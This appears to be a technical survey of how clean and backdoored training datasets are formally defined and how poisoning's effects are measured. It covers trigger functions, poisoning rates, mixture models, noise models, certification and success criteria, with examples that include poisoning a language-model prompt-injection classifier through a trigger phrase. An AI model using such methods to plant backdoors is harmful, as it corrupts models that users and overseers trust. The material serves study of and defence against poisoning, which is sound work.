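# Clean and Backdoored Datasets: Formal Definitions and Measures of How Poisoning Changes Training

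## What is compared: datasets, training runs and backdoors

In a backdoor poisoning attack, an attacker alters a small part of the data used to train a machine-learning model, or adds a small amount of new data. The trained model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output the attacker chose whenever an input contains a particular pattern. To measure the attack's effect, researchers compare training on the poisoned data with training on the data as it would have been without the attacker. They define the two datasets in more than one way and use many measures of the difference between the training runs. These measures often disagree, and a model can appear unchanged by one measure but thoroughly altered by another.

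### Training, loss and risk

A training set is a list of examples. In image classification, where much of the research on backdoors took place, each example pairs an image x with a label y, the image's class. A model is a function f_θ that takes an image and returns a score for every class, and its prediction is the class with the highest score. The parameters θ are the numbers that determine which function it is, with thousands in a simple classifier and billions in a large network.

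The loss L(f_θ(x), y) is a number that is small when the model's scores agree with the label and large when they do not. A training algorithm searches for parameters that make the total loss over the n training examples small:

minimise over θ: L(f_θ(x_1), y_1) + … + L(f_θ(x_n), y_n)

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for deep networks. The usual algorithms start from random parameters, go through the examples in random order and adjust the parameters a little at each step. A random seed fixes these choices. Training on the same data with different seeds usually gives different parameters and slightly different predictions, so two training runs can differ even without an attacker.

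The user minimizes loss on the training set to get low risk, which is the expected loss on inputs from a stated distribution, such as the images the model will process in use. No one can average over all possible images, so researchers estimate risk on a test set kept out of training. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. The distribution must be stated because a model with a backdoor has low risk on ordinary images and high risk on images that carry the attacker's pattern.

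### How a backdoor gets in

Suppose a training set holds 10,000 labelled images, 1,000 in each of ten classes numbered 0 to 9. An attacker picks 100 images from outside class 0, paints a small white square in the corner of each, and changes their labels to 0. The square is the trigger, class 0 is the target class, and the 100 altered images are the poisoned examples. The trigger function τ turns an ordinary example into a poisoned one by painting the square and changing the label to 0. The poisoning rate ρ is the fraction of the final training set that is poisoned, here 100/10,000, or 1%. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) separately defines the "class poisoning ratio", the fraction of a single class that is poisoned. Class 0 now has 1,100 images, of which 100 are poisoned, so its class poisoning ratio is about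 9%.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard early example of such an attack in *BadNets*. They trained a network to misread handwritten digits that had a bright pixel or small pattern in the corner.

The attacker in the example does not touch the training algorithm. The learner minimises the same loss as before, which Guo and colleagues write as a sum of two parts. In the example, 9,900 terms come from ordinary images and 100 from poisoned ones. Learning to link the white square to class 0 lowers the poisoned part and barely raises the ordinary part, provided that ordinary images hardly ever have a white square in that corner. Gu and colleagues checked this for their digits and found that the corner was always dark in the original images.

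In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples keep labels that a human would accept as correct, so the model must learn the trigger without any obvious mismatch between image and label. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) uses "dirty-label" for attacks like the one above, where the attacker replaces the true label.

Researchers usually judge a backdoor attack by clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. The attacker needs both to be high. If the chosen output is 0, a model that answers 0 to every image has a perfect attack success rate, but no one would use it because its clean accuracy on ten equal classes is only 10%.

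Papers differ over which triggered inputs to count when measuring the attack success rate. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), defines the rate over test samples with the trigger in general, while Guo and colleagues leave out images whose true class is already the target. The second convention is safer because it doesn't count correct classifications as successful attacks. On a balanced ten-class test set, a clean model that ignores the trigger and classifies every image correctly would score 10% under the first convention and 0% under the second.

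### Poisoning without a backdoor

Other attackers poison training data for different purposes. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), distinguishes backdoor poisoning from availability poisoning, which lowers a model's overall performance, and from targeted poisoning, which changes the model's predictions on a few chosen inputs.

An experiment similar to the example above shows how different the first two look to an outside observer. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 clean images of handwritten digits and kept 2,000 images for testing. They then trained the classifiers again with 400 of the training images (5%) poisoned. In one version, they gave each of the 400 a random wrong label without changing the image (label flipping). In the other, they stamped a 3×3 white square into the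 bottom-right corner of 400 images from outside class 0 and relabelled them 0. They measured the attack success rate on test images from the other nine classes with the square added.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, label flipping | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Attack success rate, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.05% | 87.65% | 90.10% | 98.56% |
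| Linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 81.25% | 83.30% | 99.61% |
| Random forest | 94.75% | 94.20% | 94.80% | 100.00% |

Logistic regression got 48 more test images wrong after label flipping. After the backdoor attack it got one more right, but it assigned nearly every triggered image to class 0. Khan and Abusaqer used a single fixed seed, so a difference of one image isn't meaningful, but the attack success rates are far too high to be due to chance. Someone monitoring ordinary accuracy might notice the label flipping, at least with the two linear classifiers, but the backdoor barely changes that accuracy.

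Targeted poisoning needs no trigger. The attacker chooses a specific input, such as a photograph, and arranges the training data so that the model misclassifies that input, unaltered, at test time. With a single target, one training run shows only whether the attack worked that time, so researchers have to repeat the training to learn how reliable it is. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports results for 72 networks at each of three poison levels (0%, 0.5% and 5%). The validation accuracy curves look the same at all three levels. The attack is measured by a score that falls below zero when the model ranks the attacker's label highest. This score was above zero for every network without poison, below zero for every network at 5%, and above zero for some networks and below zero for others at 0.5%.

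Some targets are also harder to attack than others. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) starts from the idea that if clean models classify an input correctly and consistently, it is hard to change that prediction with a few poisoned examples. Its measure averages correctness on that input over N passes through the data and M random starting points. These differences between inputs matter less to a backdoor attacker, who wants one trigger to work on nearly all of them.

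### Four things that can depart

"Training distortion" is a convenient description of the gap between a poisoned training run and its clean counterpart, but it is not an established term in poisoning research. It is a technical term in vector quantization, which compresses data by replacing each data point with an entry from a short codebook. There, training distortion is the quantizer's average error on the data used to design it, and *Improved Minimax Bounds on the Test and Training Distortion* uses the term in this sense. In the poisoning paper *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020), "distortion" refers to how much the attacker may change the data, rather than to the effect of that change on training.

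The closest related work, from software testing, is *Distortion and Faults in Machine Learning Software* (Nakajima, 2019). It calls one set of trained parameters "more distorted" than another when the values of a chosen "observer function" for the two differ by more than a threshold. Nakajima tested this on a digit classifier with a deliberately planted bug, whose accuracy on the standard data was indistinguishable from that of the correct program. When both programs were trained on slightly altered images, test accuracy fell by about 0.1 for the correct one and about 0.4 for the faulty one. Nakajima concedes that the degree of distortion depends on the observer function, and that a badly chosen one may show no difference.

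Poisoning research also has no single agreed measure of how much poisoning changes training, partly because the change can be measured in the data, the parameters, the outputs, or the response to more poison.

Datasets can be compared without training a model. In the running example, 100 of the 10,000 entries differ. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) instead compares the distributions behind the entries, with separate symbols for clean examples (μ_cl), triggered examples (μ_bd) and the mixture that the learner receives (μ_poi). Both kinds of comparison avoid the randomness of training, but they don't measure the effect on the learner. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiment, label flipping and the backdoor changed the same number of digits, so a count of altered entries would rate the two attacks as equal.

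The natural way to compare parameters is to take the difference θ_poi − θ_cl between the values training finds with and without the poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that, when the losses are analytic (a strong form of smoothness) and the clean problem has a well-behaved optimum, small poisoning rates ρ shift the parameters in proportion to ρ but generally raise the risk on clean data in proportion to ρ². Cutting the poisoning rate to a tenth therefore reduces the parameter shift to about a tenth and the extra clean risk to about a hundredth. The result does not predict attack success.

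Most experiments report outputs, and the comparison has to cover triggered inputs as well as ordinary ones. Gu and colleagues also built a traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor that made it mislabel signs bearing a yellow square. Its accuracy on those signs was 1.3%. The honestly trained network also did worse on them, with an accuracy of 82.0% compared with 90.0% on plain signs. Some of the failure therefore comes from the square itself, and the honest network's accuracy is needed to measure how much.

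The response to more poison is a slope or a curve, while the other three are single comparisons. The effect of another hundred poisoned images depends heavily on how many are already in the dataset. For logistic regression on digits, Khan and Abusaqer found an attack success rate of 98.56% at a poisoning rate of 5% and 98.84% at 20%, so 1,200 further poisoned images added only 0.28 percentage points. Nearly all of the effect came from the first 400. Their figures don't show how it built up over those 400, a range that includes the running example's rate of 1%. No general rule connects the poisoning rate to the success rate. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) lists among its open problems when it is impossible to bound the relation between the two rates by any constant.

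### The missing clean side

Each of these comparisons uses a clean reference, which may be the original data, the parameters and outputs that training on that data would have produced, or, for the response curve, its value at zero poison. Researchers have these references because they poisoned the data themselves. A defender normally has little besides the suspect dataset. In *SCR* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned samples, the defender controls the training and can read every example, but does not know whether the dataset is poisoned or, if it is, the amount and type of poison, the trigger or the target class.

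Even a crude check such as counting labels has this problem. In the running example, class 0 ends up with 1,100 images while the other nine classes average 989, which looks suspicious to someone who knows that the classes started out equal. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) considers label counting as a defence but rejects it because real datasets are often uneven. The clean data in its own experiments were already highly skewed.

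Many defences therefore assume that the defender has a small set of examples known to be clean. *SCR* does so, as does the test for poison in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, which leaves open the minimum amount of clean data such a test needs. A clean reference set lets the defender estimate clean accuracy, but it does not restore the 100 original images and labels or let the defender determine which parameters the full clean dataset would have produced.

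Gu and colleagues describe a user with even less to compare against. This user has only an accuracy threshold, perhaps taken from a simpler model trained in-house, and accepts any model that reaches it on held-out images. In their single-pixel digit attacks on one target class at a time, the backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the honestly trained network, and in some cases slightly below it. The backdoored networks would therefore have met almost any threshold that the honestly trained network could meet.

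## Clean and backdoored datasets as edited lists and as mixed distributions

The simplest way to define a backdoored dataset is as an edited copy of the clean one. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, give a typical version. The attacker sees a clean training set S and has a budget, the largest fraction of S that they may change. They split S into a part to poison, S_P, and a part to leave alone, S_C, and apply the trigger function τ to every example in S_P. The learner then trains on

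S_C ∪ τ(S_P)

In the running example, S is the original 10,000 images, S_P is the 100 that the attacker picked, and τ(S_P) is the altered versions of those 100. Khaddaj and colleagues also state goals for the trained model's behaviour, but S, S_P and τ determine the dataset.

This definition does not use probability. S is clean because it is the list before the attacker changed it, regardless of its source or how many labelling mistakes it contains.

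The attacker may choose S_P in any way, and the choice can change how well the attack works even when the clean set, trigger and poisoning rate stay the same. In *Diversity Matters*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) poison 20 of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset. They use a pretrained network to turn every photograph outside the target class into a vector of features, group the vectors into 20 clusters, and poison the photograph nearest the centre of each cluster. Over three datasets and two kinds of trigger, with budgets of 20 to 150 images, the attack succeeded 96.30% of the time on average. This method beat the best rival selection method in each setting by an average of 4.60 percentage points.

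### Replacing examples and adding them

In Khaddaj and colleagues' definition, the attacker replaces examples in the dataset. Guo and colleagues instead merge a benign dataset with a separate set of poisoned examples, so no clean example is removed. The attacker's access determines which version is realistic. An attacker who posts images online for a web scraper to collect can only add examples. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* describes another route, editing a Wikipedia page just before a scheduled snapshot, which replaces text that would otherwise have been in the dataset.

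With 100 poisoned images, the running example comes out as follows.

| | Replacement | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the training set | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| Clean images remaining | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Poisoning rate ρ | 1% | 0.990% |
| Images labelled 0 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Share of class 0 with the trigger | 9.09% | 9.09% |

The two rates are nearly equal here, but the difference grows as more images are poisoned. Replacing 5,000 of the 10,000 images gives a rate of 50%, while adding 5,000 gives 33%. *CatBack* (2025), a paper on attacks against tabular data, adds m poisoned examples to n clean ones and calls m/n the poisoning rate. By that measure, adding 5,000 images also gives a rate of 50%, and adding 10,000 gives 100% even though half the dataset is still clean. If r is the rate measured this way, the poisoned share of the final training set is ρ = r/(1 + r).

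Other papers divide the number of poisoned examples by the size of one class. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, study two equally large classes and let π be the fraction of the source class that the attacker shifts and relabels. The poison makes up π/2 of the whole dataset, so their 2% is 1% in the terms used here. A reader comparing budgets across papers has to check the denominator first, and the number of poisoned examples is often easier to compare than the rate.

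Addition also changes the comparison with clean training. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, fine-tuned a small language model to sort user prompts into harmless ones and "injections", which try to override a system's instructions. To poison the dataset, Lelle copied k injection prompts, put a trigger phrase in front of each copy and labelled the copies harmless. The originals, which replacement would have removed, stayed in the dataset with their correct labels. The model therefore saw each of these prompts with both labels, and only the trigger phrase distinguished the two versions.

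Lelle chose addition to keep the model's exposure to clean examples constant as k changed. Addition keeps the number of clean examples in the dataset constant, but the model's exposure to them during training can still fall slightly. Each run stopped after at most 200 steps of 16 examples, or 3,200 examples. A run that reaches this limit shows the model each of the 546 clean prompts about 5.9 times without poison, and about 5.6 times when 25 poisoned prompts are added. Both constructions therefore change something besides the trigger. Replacement removes clean examples, while addition makes the dataset larger and, if the number of steps is fixed, reduces the training on each clean example.

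### Choosing examples by coin toss

An edited list describes one particular dataset. To prove what an attack will do on data that nobody has collected yet, theorists need an account of where the examples come from. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* gives one for two classes, labelled 0 and 1. The clean examples (X_i, Y_i) are independent draws from the clean distribution μ_cl. For each example the attacker tosses a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. On tails the example stays as it is. On heads the attacker adds a fixed vector η to the input and sets the label to 0, whatever it was before:

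(X_i, Y_i) → (X_i + η, 0)

If μ_bd is the distribution of examples altered in this way, every example that the learner receives is a draw from the mixture

μ_poi = (1 − ρ) μ_cl + ρ μ_bd

Each coin is independent of the examples and of the other coins, so the poisoned dataset is again a set of independent draws from a single distribution. The main advantage of this definition is that standard theorems about learning from independent draws also apply to the poisoned data. The statistics review *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) also uses independent coin tosses to choose which examples to poison.

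When a dataset is drawn from the mixed distribution, the number of poisoned examples is random. For n examples, it follows a binomial distribution with mean nρ and standard deviation √(nρ(1 − ρ)). With 10,000 images and ρ = 1%, the mean is 100, which is the exact number under the list definition, and the standard deviation is √99, or about 10. About 96% of datasets drawn this way therefore contain between 80 and 120 poisoned images.

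The difference matters mainly for small attacks, and recent attacks are small. At the rate that Yang and colleagues use on CIFAR-10, choosing independently at random whether to poison each image would poison 20 images on average, with a standard deviation of 4.5. If the expected number were one, about 37% of the datasets would contain no poisoned images and would be identical to the clean list, even though they were drawn from a backdoored distribution.

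The coin tosses also don't depend on the labels. In a ten-class version of the example, about 10 of the 100 chosen images would already belong to class 0 and would gain a white square without changing label. The attacker in the running example avoids class 0, and could do the same with coins by tossing only for images in the other nine classes and raising the chance of heads to 1.11%. The draws would still be independent, because the decision about each image depends only on that image.

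However, the mixture formula would no longer hold exactly. Removing images only from the other classes raises class 0's share of the untouched images from 10% to 10.1%, so they no longer follow μ_cl. The same happens in Seddik and Seddik's model, where the untouched examples of the source class have weight (1 − π)/2 while those of the target class keep their full weight of 1/2. When the attacker adds poison instead of replacing clean examples, the clean part keeps its distribution and the formula still holds.

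The last assumption is that the trigger is a constant shift. Painting a white square adds a fixed η only if the pixels it covers have the same values in every image. This was true of Gu and colleagues' digits because their corners were dark. In ordinary photographs the corner varies, so the same white square changes different images by different amounts. Blending a faint second picture into each image isn't a constant shift either, because the change depends on the image. Such attacks can still be described by a mixture in which μ_bd is the distribution of τ(X, Y) for any trigger function τ, but results proved for a constant η do not automatically carry over.

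### An attacker who sees the data first

Theorists studied learning from corrupted data long before anyone described backdoors. In Huber's 1964 contamination model, the learner draws from (1 − ρ)D + ρE, where D is the true distribution and E is any distribution the attacker chooses. The coin-toss definition of a backdoored dataset is the case in which E is μ_bd. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out that Huber's model limits only the expected number of corrupted points, not the actual number.

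Later models give the attacker more information. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines three such models for learning a rule c that assigns one of two labels to each input. Every clean example is a pair (x, c(x)) with x drawn independently. The expected number of corrupted examples is the same in all four models, and the corrupted examples can be anything.

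| Model | Who picks which examples change | What the attacker has seen |
|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | Chance | None of the sampled examples |
| Malicious noise | Chance, one example at a time | The examples so far |
| Strong malicious noise | Chance | The whole dataset and which examples are open to change |
| Nasty noise | The attacker | The whole dataset |

Choosing which examples to change helps an attacker most when an important kind of example is rare. Suppose that only 80 of the 10,000 training images show a seven with a bar through its stem. Under nasty noise at a rate of 1%, the attacker can change about 100 images, which is usually enough to replace all 80 and leave the learner with no barred sevens. Under malicious noise at the same rate, the attacker has a 1% chance of being able to change each image, and so can change fewer than one barred seven on average. The unchanged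 examples are still a random sample of clean data under malicious noise, but not necessarily under nasty noise, because there the attacker chooses which ones to leave.

Blanc and colleagues prove that the importance of this power depends on whether the learning algorithm must work for every distribution of inputs or only for one fixed distribution. In the first case, any class of rules that is efficiently learnable with malicious noise is also efficiently learnable with nasty noise at the same noise rate, though with a larger error. In the second case, the gap can be arbitrarily large. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are classes of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn with malicious noise at some rate, while no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at a thousandth of that rate. The proof uses classes built for the purpose, so it doesn't show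 that image classifiers have such a gap, but it does rule out a general guarantee that results for randomly placed poison extend to poison whose placement the attacker chooses.

A careful choice of S_P also breaks independence between entries. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) illustrates this with fair coin flips recorded as 0 or 1. The attacker sees all the flips, may change up to half of them, and turns every instance of the rarer outcome into the more common one. The result is all zeros or all ones, each with probability one half. Each entry on its own still has the distribution of a fair coin flip, but any one entry now determines all the others.

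The clustering attack by Yang and colleagues has the same effect in a weaker form. It poisons one photograph from each cluster, so if two photographs share a cluster and one is poisoned, the other must be clean. Adding or removing an unrelated photograph can also move the cluster boundaries and change which others the attacker picks. Even if the clean photographs were drawn independently, the poisoned dataset is not a set of independent draws from any μ_poi, so bounds that assume such draws do not apply directly.

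Blanc and Valiant also show that if the learner collects a much larger dataset and trains on a random subset of it, an attacker who has seen all the data has almost no advantage over one who had to commit to a distribution in advance. Their bound on the larger dataset's size grows with the fourth power of the subset's size, which is 10^16 for a subset of 10,000 examples, before other factors. The bound may be far from tight, but they prove that some polynomial increase is unavoidable. The method therefore offers little to someone with a fixed set of training images.

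### Sets of permitted changes

A certificate is a proved bound on what any attack within a budget can do, so proving one requires a definition that covers all those attacks at once. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) starts from the actual training set D and defines the set of all datasets that the attacker could turn it into. The paper uses two such sets.

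In the first set, the attacker may change at most k examples. Each input feature, such as the brightness of a pixel, may change by at most ε, and the label by at most ν. For classification, ν = 0 keeps labels fixed, which gives clean-label attacks, and ν = 1 allows them to change. Setting ε = 0 gives label flipping. In the second set, the attacker may replace up to k examples with arbitrary ones.

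If pixel values run from 0 to 1, painting a white square on a black corner changes some pixels by 1. The attack in the running example therefore lies in the first set only if k is at least 100, ν is 1 and ε is 1. A certificate for ε = 0.1 would not cover it for any k. But with ε = 1, any image can become any other, so the bounded set is as large as the set of arbitrary substitutions.

Besides backdoored datasets, both sets include datasets with random damage, flipped labels or changes that have no effect, because a certificate has to hold for the worst member. Neither set assumes independence. Sosnin and colleagues let the attacker know the data, the training settings and the parameters at every step.

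Their definition of a clean dataset is stricter than that of Khaddaj and colleagues in one respect. They define it as a list in a fixed order, which the learner trains on with a fixed random seed, and each altered example takes the original's place in the list. Both definitions keep the number of examples constant, so they exclude attacks that add examples.

### Random splittings and random triggers

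*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari et al.) treats the entire dataset as a single random draw, a sequence of n labelled examples. It doesn't assume that the examples are independent, but it does require the clean sequence to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering the examples doesn't change the probability of the sequence.

Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable sequences need not be independent. Blanc and Valiant's altered coin flips are exchangeable, since a row of identical outcomes is the same in any order. So is a record of which images an attacker poisoned after picking exactly 100 of the 10,000 at random. Each image at first has a 1% chance of being poisoned. If the first turns out to be poisoned, the chance for the second falls to 99 in 9,999, or 0.990%, but reordering the images doesn't change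 the probabilities. A list that always has its classes in the same order is not exchangeable, but shuffling makes any list exchangeable, so exchangeability is a weak assumption about a training set by itself. It is a stronger assumption when the sequence also includes future inputs, because a new camera can make tomorrow's photographs differ from the training photographs even if the training set has been shuffled.

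The attack has two random parts. The first is a "splitting", a rule that divides the dataset into k examples to poison and n − k to leave alone. This rule can be deterministic. In an example from Esfandiari and colleagues, an employee, X-Doe, wants the company's face-recognition system to let them into an area reserved for a manager, so the attacker selects the first k photographs of X-Doe. To make the system accept an outsider as an employee, the attacker might instead choose photographs of different people at random. In a third example, an optimisation procedure with a random starting point searches for the images that would make the attack most effective.

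The second part is the trigger, which Esfandiari and colleagues build from Markov kernels. A Markov kernel is like a function except that it turns an input into a probability distribution over outputs, from which chance then picks one. An ordinary function is the special case in which a single output has probability 1. The trigger uses one kernel to produce the new image and another to produce the new label. Putting a patch at the same coordinates on every photograph of X-Doe is an ordinary function, while putting it at random coordinates, so that the model learns to recognise it anywhere, requires a kernel. Writing t for the trigger, D_P for the k chosen examples and D_C for the rest, the whole attack is

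D → (D_P, D_C) → (t(D_P), D_C) → t(D_P) ⊎ D_C

where ⊎ merges the two parts and keeps any repeated examples. If neither the splitting nor the trigger involves chance, this reduces to the edited list of Khaddaj and colleagues. The coin-toss definition doesn't quite fit, because k is a fixed number here and the number of heads is random. It fits once the number of heads is known, provided that the coins pick at least one example and not all of them.

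The third example above is based on Witches' Brew, a targeted poisoning attack that makes small changes to several training images. Witches' Brew is not a backdoor attack, so the definition of a "trigger poison attack" is wider than its name suggests. The definition also fits Witches' Brew only loosely, because the trigger in the formula changes one example at a time without access to the others, whereas Witches' Brew adjusts its chosen images together.

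Esfandiari and colleagues' definition covers attacks that alter examples but not attacks that add them. They justify this partly by arguing that a dataset that suddenly grew would look suspicious. That argument fits a published archive better than a continuing web crawl, which is expected to grow. They also exclude attacks in which the label on the poisoned examples differs from the label the attacker wants at test time, because these would count as failures under their measure of success. They allow only a finite set of labels, which rules out models that predict a quantity such as a price.

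### Clean labels in a poisoned dataset

These definitions set different conditions for a clean dataset. Khaddaj and colleagues and Sosnin and colleagues need only the list as it was before the attack. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* requires independent draws from μ_cl, while Esfandiari and colleagues require only exchangeability. The malicious and nasty noise models require both independent draws and correct labels, because every clean example has the label c(x) by definition.

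Correct labels are neither necessary nor sufficient for a dataset to be clean, although checking them seems the most natural test and the only one that someone could apply by looking at the examples. Annotators sometimes mislabel images, and a dataset with their mistakes is still the dataset as it would have been without an attack. More seriously, an attacker can plant a backdoor while leaving every label correct.

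The obvious way to do so, putting the white square on images that already belong to class 0, tends to work badly. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) explains that if the model can already recognise these images from their ordinary features, it gains little by learning the square and will probably ignore it. The paper therefore alters the images slightly, making them harder to classify while a person would still accept the label, and then adds the trigger. The trigger is now the easiest clue to the class, so the model learns to rely on it.

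Suppose the attacker does this to 100 of the 1,000 images in class 0. The poisoning rate is 1%, as before, and 10% of class 0 now has the trigger. Every class still has exactly 1,000 images, so counting labels doesn't reveal the poisoning. The attacker can poison at most 10% of the dataset this way, because class 0 has only 1,000 images to alter.

Khaddaj and colleagues created a backdoor by pasting pictures of hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The photographs kept their correct label, "cat". Adding a hat to a photograph of something else then made the trained model more likely to answer "cat".

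In some clean-label attacks, the poisoned examples do not contain the trigger. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes one that slightly modifies images of the target class so that a network represents them in nearly the same way as images with the trigger. It also describes attacks on language models in which the poisoned sentences share no words with the trigger phrase, yet the phrase still triggers the backdoor at test time. These attacks also don't fit the list definition, because Khaddaj and colleagues use a single function τ both to alter the training examples and to trigger the model later. To cover attacks where these alterations differ, the definition needs a separate function for each.

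Guo and colleagues define clean-label attacks as those in which the attacker supplies the images and the legitimate trainer labels them. A human would usually accept the resulting labels. But if the trainer uses an automatic labeller and the attacker's changes fool it, an attack can meet this definition even though the poisoned images have wrong labels.

Esfandiari and colleagues mention an attack that adds only real images with their correct labels, chosen so that together they teach the model a false correlation. Since the attacker hasn't altered any of these examples, inspecting them one at a time could not separate them from the rest, and they count as poisoned only because of who added them and why.

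## Definitions that depend on how the trained model behaves

An attacker can alter a training set without changing how the trained model behaves. For instance, adding a white square to images that already belong to class 0 may have no effect. The definitions based on edited lists and mixed distributions still count such a dataset as backdoored, so many papers add conditions on the trained model.

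A larger alteration isn't always a more effective one. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on two classes of CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 5%. They varied the trigger's strength α in training but fixed it at 0.5 in testing, since a real attacker may have to make do with a small sticker on a stop sign. As α rose, the attack success rate reached a peak and then fell, while clean accuracy went up. For a linear model trained with squared loss, they prove that the model's weight in the direction of the trigger is approximately

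Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C are positive and don't depend on α. The weight grows with α at first, but shrinks roughly as 1/α once α is large, because a strong trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to fit that a small weight is enough. With plentiful data and a loss such as the logistic loss, the model approaches the one that the learner would get by leaving out the poisoned examples. Inputs with a trigger as strong as the training one still get the attacker's label, but the weaker test trigger no longer does much.

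### Effectiveness and imperceptibility

Khaddaj and colleagues state two goals for the attacker. They write f(z; S) for some score on example z after training on S, such as the probability that the trained model predicts z's label. The performance on a set S′ after training on S is the average score:

Perf(S → S′) = (1/|S′|) × the sum of f(z; S) over all z in S′

The attacker wants the following, where S_C ∪ τ(S_P) is the backdoored dataset and S′ is a set of inputs of interest:

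- **Effectiveness:** Perf(S_C ∪ τ(S_P) → τ(S′)) is large.
- **Imperceptibility:** Perf(S_C ∪ τ(S_P) → S′) ≈ Perf(S → S′).

The trigger function τ also changes the label, so performance on τ(S′) is measured against the attacker's label. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiment with logistic regression, the performance in the effectiveness condition is the attack success rate, 98.56%, and the two sides of the imperceptibility condition are 90.10% and 90.05%. This attack meets both conditions on any reasonable reading. But Khaddaj and colleagues don't say how large "large" is or how close the two sides must be, so an attack that lowered clean accuracy by two percentage points might pass or fail.

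Models with the same average accuracy can also make different predictions. Two models with 90% accuracy on 2,000 test images each misclassify 200, and if no image is misclassified by both, they disagree on 400. Under the stricter condition in *DeBackdoor* (2025), the backdoored model should give the same result as "an equivalent clean model" on any clean input. Taken literally, this would rule out most attacks on deep networks, since retraining on clean data with another random seed already changes some predictions. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) requires only that the attack preserve the model's overall performance on clean inputs.

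Only the imperceptibility condition involves a clean model. If a model trained on clean data already gave the attacker's label to triggered inputs, the attack would count as effective even though it changed nothing. Later in their paper, Khaddaj and colleagues express effectiveness as the average output on triggered examples when the training set contains all the poisoned examples, minus the average output on triggered examples when the training set contains none. This difference excludes what the clean model would have done anyway.

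### Standard, backdoor and perceivable risk

The survey by Li and colleagues uses three risks to describe an attack, each the probability of an event for an example (x, y) from the clean distribution. Here x′ is the image x with the trigger, and s(y) is the label the attacker wants for an image of class y.

| Risk | Event |
|---|---|
| Standard risk, R_s | The model misclassifies x |
| Backdoor risk, R_b | The model's answer to x′ is not s(y) |
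| Perceivable risk, R_p | A person or a program detects x′ as malicious |

The backdoor risk is one minus the attack success rate. Because s can depend on y, the definition also covers attacks that send each class to a different wrong label.

Perceivable risk concerns the triggered images themselves, whereas Khaddaj and colleagues' imperceptibility concerns the model's performance on clean inputs. A large white square used as a trigger could have a perceivable risk near 1 and still leave clean accuracy unchanged. Perceivable risk also depends on the person or detector inspecting the images, so a new detector can raise it without any change to the dataset.

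Li and colleagues combine the risks into a single quantity for the attacker to minimise. In the notation used here, it is

R_s(S_C) + λ₁ R_b(S_P) + λ₂ R_p(S_P)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that are not negative. Attacks in the style of BadNets have a fixed trigger, λ₂ = 0 and λ₁ = |S_P|/|S_C|. In the running example, λ₁ is 100/9,900, and multiplying the whole expression by 9,900 gives the number of mistakes on the whole training set. The learner therefore minimises the attacker's objective simply by training as usual, although in practice it uses a smooth loss instead of counting mistakes. An infinite λ₂ gives attacks that may not use a detectable trigger at all.

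This framework scores an attack but sets no threshold for success. It also measures standard risk in absolute terms, without comparing it to the risk of a model trained on clean data. A standard risk of 10% would be unremarkable for Khan and Abusaqer's logistic regression, which did about as badly without poison, but it would be a serious loss for a network that normally gets 99% of digits right.

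### Success up to a constant factor

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* does compare the poisoned model with the clean one. Write r_cl(f) for the risk of a model f on clean inputs and r_bd(f) for its risk on triggered inputs, where the right answer is the attacker's label. An attack is successful if

max{r_cl(f_poi), r_bd(f_poi)} ≲ r_cl(f_cl)

where f_poi is the model trained on poisoned data and f_cl the model trained on clean data. The symbol ≲ means that, as the number of training examples n grows, the ratio of the left side to the right eventually stays at or below some constant C, up to a margin that vanishes. Both risks of the poisoned model must therefore be at most a constant times the clean model's risk on clean inputs.

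The constant C can be any number that doesn't depend on n. An attack that doubles the risk on clean inputs at every sample size still counts as successful, with C = 2, even though a user who compared the two models would notice the damage. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) object in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a very large C might satisfy the definition without meaningfully bounding the risk on triggered inputs.

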